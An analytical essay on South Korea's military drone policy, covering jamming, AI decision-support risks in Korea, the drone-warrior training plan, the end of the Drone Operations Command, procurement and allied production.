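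Drones can get around jamming in two main ways. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. The other way is onboard guidance, where the drone's own software takes over once the link fails. *Why Do Great Powers Struggle Against Smaller States?* (Takahama, 2026) summarises a CSIS analysis that lists uncrewed systems and AI as two major Russian military priorities, including systems meant to work under jamming without outside communication.

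Both methods weaken a defence that relies on jamming. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The Race for Drone Dominance on the Korean Peninsula* describes a South Korean counter-drone system that listens for drones, scrambles their signals and shoots them down with lasers. Scrambling the control signal doesn't work on a drone that has no radio link, so the defence would have to depend more on its sensors and lasers. Bahk reports that at an army exercise in October 2026, troops demonstrated a jammer, armoured vehicles firing at drones and a laser that set one alight. That mix is sensible, but stopping a hundred drones is much harder than shooting down one in a demonstration.

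Yang attributes the loss of human control to the desire to decide faster. Jamming gives armies another reason to automate the final attack, even if they are in no hurry, because automation can help drones survive it. Fibre-optic control avoids the need for this automation, since the pilot can keep steering, or abort the attack, until the last moment.

### The risk of error and escalation in Korea

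Suon Choi, a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, thinks military AI could improve South Korea's surveillance, target recognition and decision support against North Korea. But Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, warns that imperfect systems may misread data or an adversary's behaviour. Faster decisions would leave less time to manage a crisis and fewer chances to communicate or de-escalate.

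This matters especially in Korea because the South plans to strike North Korean missiles before launch if an attack seems imminent. If an AI system mistook an exercise for preparations to fire, and commanders acted on its advice, the South could start a war.

Keeping a person in the decision reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Blanchard and Bruun describe speed as a main reason for adopting AI decision support and also a main source of its danger, because people have less time to check its output. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The line between advice and autonomy isn't fixed either. The Patriot air-defence system, which South Korea uses, for example, has a manual mode in which operators control engagements and an automatic mode in which it engages targets by itself.

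At the October exercise, an AI system recommended weapons and a battalion commander made the final decision. The exercise shows how the army intends to work, but not whether a commander would reject a bad recommendation if dozens more were waiting. The army also wants one person to operate several machines, so that person would have less attention for each. The government is backing a five-year, 95.3 billion won project, led by Korea Aerospace Industries, to develop AI chips and autonomous control for military drones and satellites, according to OECD's *South Korea Develops Domestic AI Semiconductors for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026).

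Yang's warning addresses only part of Choi's concern. He recognises that faster machines leave less time to stop an escalation, but the only bad data he discusses is data that an enemy has corrupted. He says little about mistakes a system can make without enemy interference, such as misidentifying a target.

Blanchard and Bruun describe measures that would make "speed management" more concrete. Commanders can limit in advance what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long, and operators can have a switch to stop it. People who use decision support need to be able to question, correct or ignore its advice. Such rules could let machines fire at full speed on small drones over South Korean territory, but require a person to check the evidence before any strike across the border. The delay that Yang wants to minimise would be worth keeping for cross-border strikes, because a mistaken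 one could start a war. Firing on a drone by mistake would usually waste an interceptor, though errors in drone defence could also bring down a friendly aircraft.

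## What he wants South Korea to change, and where others disagree

Yang's name for what South Korea lacks is "drone security". In his May 2026 brief, Yang defines it as a country's ability to keep detection, decision and strike connected in real time, and to restore the connection when an enemy destroys or jams part of it. He lists four components:

- drones and counter-drone systems
- production and supply chains
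- data and communications networks
- command and control, with AI to support decisions

A country needs all four at once. A factory that makes 10,000 drones a month adds little if jamming cuts the links to them, and a good network is useless once the drones run out. Yang thinks South Korean policy still concentrates on buying equipment. It makes no strategic distinction between expendable and durable drones, and it handles drones and counter-drone systems separately even though both depend on the same technology and companies. The armed forces, the police and local governments also divide homeland defence among them, which slows decisions.

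The concept helps identify the weakest component, but it is so broad that almost any spending on technology could count towards it. Yang sets no test for it, such as how many strikes a division should still manage after losing half its drones. The brief also gives no figure for how many drones South Korea should stock or be able to make each month, so it is hard to say how far the government's plans fall short of what he wants.

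### Drones as ammunition

Yang wants South Korea's armed forces to be willing and able to use up drones like artillery shells. He puts their current fleet at about 1,200. In March he compared this unfavourably with 12,000 American and 5,000 Chinese drones, but in May he noted that only China has more in Asia. The fleet's make-up matters more than its rank, because most of the drones are for reconnaissance and very few are loitering munitions. Molloy estimates that Ukraine uses a little over 200,000 drones a month. At that rate, 1,200 would last just over four hours.

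For defence, Yang wants a layered network of cheap interceptors, interceptor drones, lasers and jammers, with AI helping to detect targets. In a June column, he cites the cost of firing missiles at cheap drones as the reason. Few dispute this, and the defence ministry also plans lasers, microwave weapons and low-cost interceptor drones. Yang still complains that frontline units have some detectors and jammers but no doctrine or network for using them together. Park Soo-chan of the Segye Ilbo also said in September that integration was unfinished.

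Yang also sees uncrewed systems as almost the only way to make up for a shrinking population. In a December 2022 column, he wrote that the number of men available for conscription each year would fall from about 280,000 to about 130,000 by around 2038, and that South Korea would struggle to keep even 350,000 troops in the 2040s. Simple arithmetic supports his forecast. With 18 months of service, 130,000 conscripts a year would put at most 195,000 in uniform at any time, compared with 420,000 when 280,000 are conscripted, and volunteers would have to make up the rest of the 350,000.

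However, manned-unmanned teaming saves manpower only if one soldier can control several machines. Bahk reports that after the army's exercise in October 2026, army leaders said they still had to solve a shortage of operators.

It also competes with cheap drones for money. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) recently flew an FA-50 light fighter in formation with a jet-powered drone, the first step towards drones that accompany the new KF-21 fighter. *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* ("South Korea's drone warfare system takes shape") (Liu, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, puts the 2027 budget for AI and manned-unmanned teaming at 772.7 billion won, up from 496.8 billion. That is nearly as much as the budget for drones and counter-drone systems. Yang wants both and doesn't say which should come first.

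### The 500,000 "drone warriors"

In September 2025 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, announced that South Korea would train 500,000 "drone warriors", roughly the whole of its armed forces. Yang thinks this spreads operators and equipment without a clear idea of what they are for. In a footnote to the May brief, he writes that the policy amounts to lessons in flying training drones, with no concrete tactics, and that South Korean industry would struggle to supply even those drones. He notes that critics call the policy government for show.

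The ministry published a fuller plan on 26 June, a month after Yang's brief. The ministry wants every service member to be able to operate a drone as they would a personal firearm, according to *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers* (Bahk, 2026). It also plans to buy more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones and to speed up K-LUCAS, a long-range loitering munition that the Seoul Shinmun says should enter service before 2030. Officials say Ukraine began with dedicated drone units and gradually spread drones to ordinary divisions, brigades and battalions. If South Korea expects the same, it makes sense to train ordinary soldiers before a war, while there is time.

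This addresses part of Yang's objection, because the ministry now pairs the training with weapons. It doesn't specify how a squad should use its drones when defending the border, which was his main point.

Reports on the plan give two drone targets, which don't conflict because they count different things. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reports a target of 110,000 drones by 2029, while other reports give 20,000 by 2030. Liu describes the 110,000 as the whole fleet in 2029 and says about 60,000 will be training drones, which leaves some 50,000 for other uses. The 20,000 includes only low-cost reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions, and none of the reports makes clear whether these are among the 50,000. Liu writes for a paper with an interest in portraying South Korea as a threat, but the figures for training and expendable drones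 match Bahk's.

The 20,000 figure is the relevant one for Yang's argument. It is a third of the number of training drones, and 20,000 drones would last three days at Ukraine's rate of use. South Korea might use them more slowly because Ukraine's front is several times longer than the inter-Korean border, but it would still need factories that could replace them within weeks.

Min-Cheol Jung, a former South Korean air-defence soldier, calls the doctrine sound but argues in *South Korea's 500,000 Drone Warriors Will Be a Hollow Force* (2026) that the army lacks the people to carry it out. Non-commissioned officers would do most of the teaching, but the army filled only 42 percent of its vacancies for them in 2024 (3,400 out of 8,100), down from 95 percent in 2020. South Korea has more than 127,000 holders of the higher civilian drone licences, but they learned on aircraft that hover by themselves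 when the pilot lets go, whereas an FPV pilot has to fly by hand the whole time.

A motivated student in Ukraine can become an FPV pilot in about 30 days. If one instructor taught ten soldiers at a time, twelve times a year, it would take more than 4,100 instructors to train 500,000 people in a year. The South Korean army was short 4,700 new non-commissioned officers in 2024. Basic flying lessons would take less time but produce less capable pilots. President Lee Jae-myung's proposal to cut service for some conscripts to about ten months would make the problem worse.

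Jung co-founded a company that tests defences against drones, and he declares this commercial interest. But his recruitment figures come from data submitted to parliament, and the shortage they show would limit the plan even if the ministry gave it the tactical purpose Yang wants. Jung also concedes that 500,000 soldiers who can recognise and report a low-flying drone would help air defence. That is a good reason to teach everyone the basics, but the scarce instructors would probably do more good training a much smaller number of full-time FPV pilots.

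### The end of the Drone Operations Command

South Korea created the Drone Operations Command in 2023 to run drone missions for all the services. By January 2026 the government had received a recommendation to abolish it. In his March column, Yang asked the government to reconsider, saying it was unwise to weaken a body dedicated to drones at such a time. In May he added that political pressure had made the armed forces much more timid about drone operations.

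The pressure came from drone flights over Pyongyang under the previous president, Yoon Suk-yeol. Prosecutors said Yoon's government sent military drones into North Korea to help justify his 2024 attempt to impose martial law. In June 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison over the incursion. AsiaOne reports that Lee's government dismantled the command in the aftermath.

The change also had a military rationale. The services had mostly used drones for reconnaissance, while the command concentrated on strikes, so one organisation tended to find targets and another to attack them. That division seems odd if, as Yang thinks, the link between detection and strike decides battles. A ministry official quoted in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026) also said that separate drone operations are harder to combine with artillery and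 aircraft. Yang could cite the specialist drone units that Ukraine and Russia have both set up, but those units fight alongside ordinary brigades, and South Korea can keep specialists inside its services.

The Defense Drone Agency replaced the command with a ceremony on 2 November 2026. Its responsibilities are narrower:

| Task | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and strike missions | Army, Air Force and Marine Corps |
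| Combining drones with other operations | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Proposing what to buy | Each service |
| Final decision on requirements | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Purchases and contracts | Defense Acquisition Program Administration |
| Concepts, testing, certification and common standards | Defense Drone Agency |

The agency has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the old headquarters. The share who are majors or above rose from 17 percent to more than half, so the number of senior officers went from about 48 to at least 50, and the cuts fell on junior and support posts. Hwang (2026), in *S. Korea launches Defense Drone Headquarters*, says the cuts came from operations, logistics and combat support, which the agency no longer needs as much.

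The agency's weak point is that it can review overlapping requests and test drones but can't order them. Oh warned on the day of the launch that it could become an extra layer of bureaucracy. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense Security Forum supports moving drones into the services but doubts that the military understands modern drone warfare. Yang's warning about losing a dedicated body is therefore stronger on procurement than on operations, where the new arrangement fits his theory better than the old one did.

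### A larger role for intelligence agencies

Yang wants intelligence agencies to help the armed forces develop drones. He points out that drones began as tools for gathering intelligence. American agencies have used flexible plans and budgets to support drones for national intelligence and covert operations, he notes. Such agencies could try a prototype without waiting years for a military requirement. He also wants intelligence agencies to be responsible for supply-chain and industrial security. He wants the government to assess dependence on foreign parts, check whether foreign drones leak data, and follow technical cooperation between North Korea, China and Russia.

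The flexibility he values weakens oversight, because secret budgets are harder for parliament to check. The case against Yoon also shows the danger that a government could use covert drone flights to provoke an enemy for its own political ends. Yang treats the affair mainly as a source of pressure on the military and proposes no safeguards against a repeat.

His proposal would be easier to accept if he separated its parts. Checking motors for Chinese components or foreign drones for data leaks carries little risk of starting a conflict. Flights into North Korea could start one, so they would need at least a named official to authorise each mission and a parliamentary committee to be told about it. Giving intelligence agencies more money for prototypes carries a risk between the two, and auditors could examine that spending in secret.

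### Why South Korea makes so few cheap drones

Yang blames the industry's weakness partly on a government rule that, from the mid-2000s, reserved military drones for small and medium-sized companies. This kept out the large firms that knew how to integrate complex systems and mass-produce them, while the small firms received too few orders to grow. He also criticises heavy regulation, closed procurement led by the military, and reliance on China for important parts.

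By his own account, however, the government abolished the rule around 2020. The rule may have delayed South Korea by many years, but it can't explain much of what has happened since. Small orders are a better explanation. Jeong (2026), in *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다* ("Creating a 2 trillion won public market for drones over five years"), reports that the country has about 600 drone makers, most with annual sales of no more than 170 million won (roughly $113,000). Many do little more than assemble Chinese parts. Public bodies buy separately and in small lots, so no company can justify a large production line.

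In its strategy of 4 June 2026, the government tries to fix this by creating about 2 trillion won (some $1.3 billion) of public demand over five years. A new office under the prime minister will combine orders from different ministries and divide them into pilot, initial and follow-on batches, so that companies can plan ahead. It will also set up common certification. Yang had called the task force behind the strategy a positive sign, but in his June column he replied that where and how the country will use the drones matters more than how much it spends.

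The sum is modest by Ukraine's standards. The 2026 budget for training drones is 33 billion won for about 11,000 drones, or 3 million won each. At that price, 2 trillion won would buy about 670,000 drones over five years, fewer than Yang says Ukraine obtained in 2023 alone. The true price per drone should be lower, because the training budget also pays for facilities and instructors, but the 2 trillion won also has to cover counter-drone systems.

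Defence spending on drones is also rising. Park Soo-chan (2026), in *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려* ("800 billion won for drones and counter-drone systems, and fears of duplicate investment"), reports that the military has proposed 806.1 billion won for 2027, up from the roughly 670 billion that Liu gives for this year. That is only about 1.1 percent of the proposed defence budget. The 806.1 billion probably overlaps with the 2 trillion won, so the two shouldn't be added.

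Park Soo-chan worries that the services will pay for several types of drone that do the same job. Some duplication is useful in a war of attrition, because an army with two suppliers can keep fighting if it loses one. But duplicate designs with different batteries, radios and controls would divide the orders again and leave every maker small. Yang's approach would work best with several factories building to a few common standards. Setting those standards is one of the new agency's jobs.

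The ministry now largely agrees with Yang on the speed of procurement. Officials say the present system is too rigid for technology that changes within weeks, and they want to field equipment first and improve it with feedback from users. They are seeking a separate law for this and a list of pre-approved commercial drones, modelled on the Pentagon's Blue UAS programme. Shin doubts that procurement habits will change easily, because the military "keep[s] trying to equip drones with expensive systems".

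### The failures at Pocheon

Six of the 17 demonstrations failed at the first Defence Drone Technology event, held at a range in Pocheon on 16 September 2026 (Jeon, 2026). A jet drone from KAI dived into the ground just after take-off, and a Segye Ilbo editorial lists a ramming attack drone, a swarm and a drone-launched missile among the other failures. The ministry called the results part of development.

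That defence of prototypes is fair, because companies that never crash anything are probably testing too little. The success rate of 11 in 17 is also higher than the 43 percent Jajcay recorded with his FPV team in Ukraine, but his team flew against Russian jamming. These drones failed on a friendly range, and Park Soo-chan reports that they had worked in rehearsal.

Other mishaps occurred around the same time. In August a loitering munition crashed into the sea during a trial, and Oh reports that investigators traced the accident to a warped door on its launch tube. At the Armed Forces Day laser demonstration on 1 October, one target drone crashed on take-off and operators cut the power to another after it left the safety area. The military blamed the weather. The Seoul Shinmun also lists radio-frequency interference among the causes of the problems in those two months, which supports Yang's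 view that securing frequencies for drones will be especially hard.

South Korea can learn from failures like these only if it changes the designs before it orders thousands, so the government's pilot batches are more useful than ordering the full planned number right away.

### Sharing production with the United States and Japan

Ahn promised that the military's new drones would use only South Korean components. Yang also wants South Korea to make motors, batteries, sensors and communications modules at home, but he thinks it can't complete the supply chain alone. He proposes that South Korea build tactical loitering munitions, Japan supply maritime drones and key parts, and the United States provide AI for autonomous operation. The three countries would adopt common standards, train together and guarantee production for one another in a crisis. He would start with the annual meeting of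 the South Korean and American defence ministers and then bring in Japan, which already has plans to build American-designed drones.

Jung's evidence suggests that Yang is right about the limits of self-reliance. Nearly nine in ten small commercial drones in South Korea come from abroad, mostly from China. The country makes excellent lithium-ion batteries but has little capacity to make the lighter lithium-polymer cells, small motors and flight controllers that FPV drones need. A strict rule requiring domestic parts would protect the military from a Chinese export ban, but it would also mean fewer, more expensive drones in the next few years.

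But the alliance doesn't yet solve the problem. Jung notes that in late 2025 most drones on the Pentagon's approved list still had motors from China, and that the United States lacks the industrial capacity to make up South Korea's shortfall. He would start with smaller steps, such as mutual recognition of certified drones and American investment in Korean component makers, which could later support Yang's larger plan.

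A promise of wartime production would be hardest to keep in a war involving all three countries, since each would want the same motors and batteries at once. Yang's division of labour also leaves software, the part of a drone that changes most, to the United States. If code has to change within weeks, as he argues, South Korean units would need the right to modify it themselves instead of waiting for an American company or an export licence.
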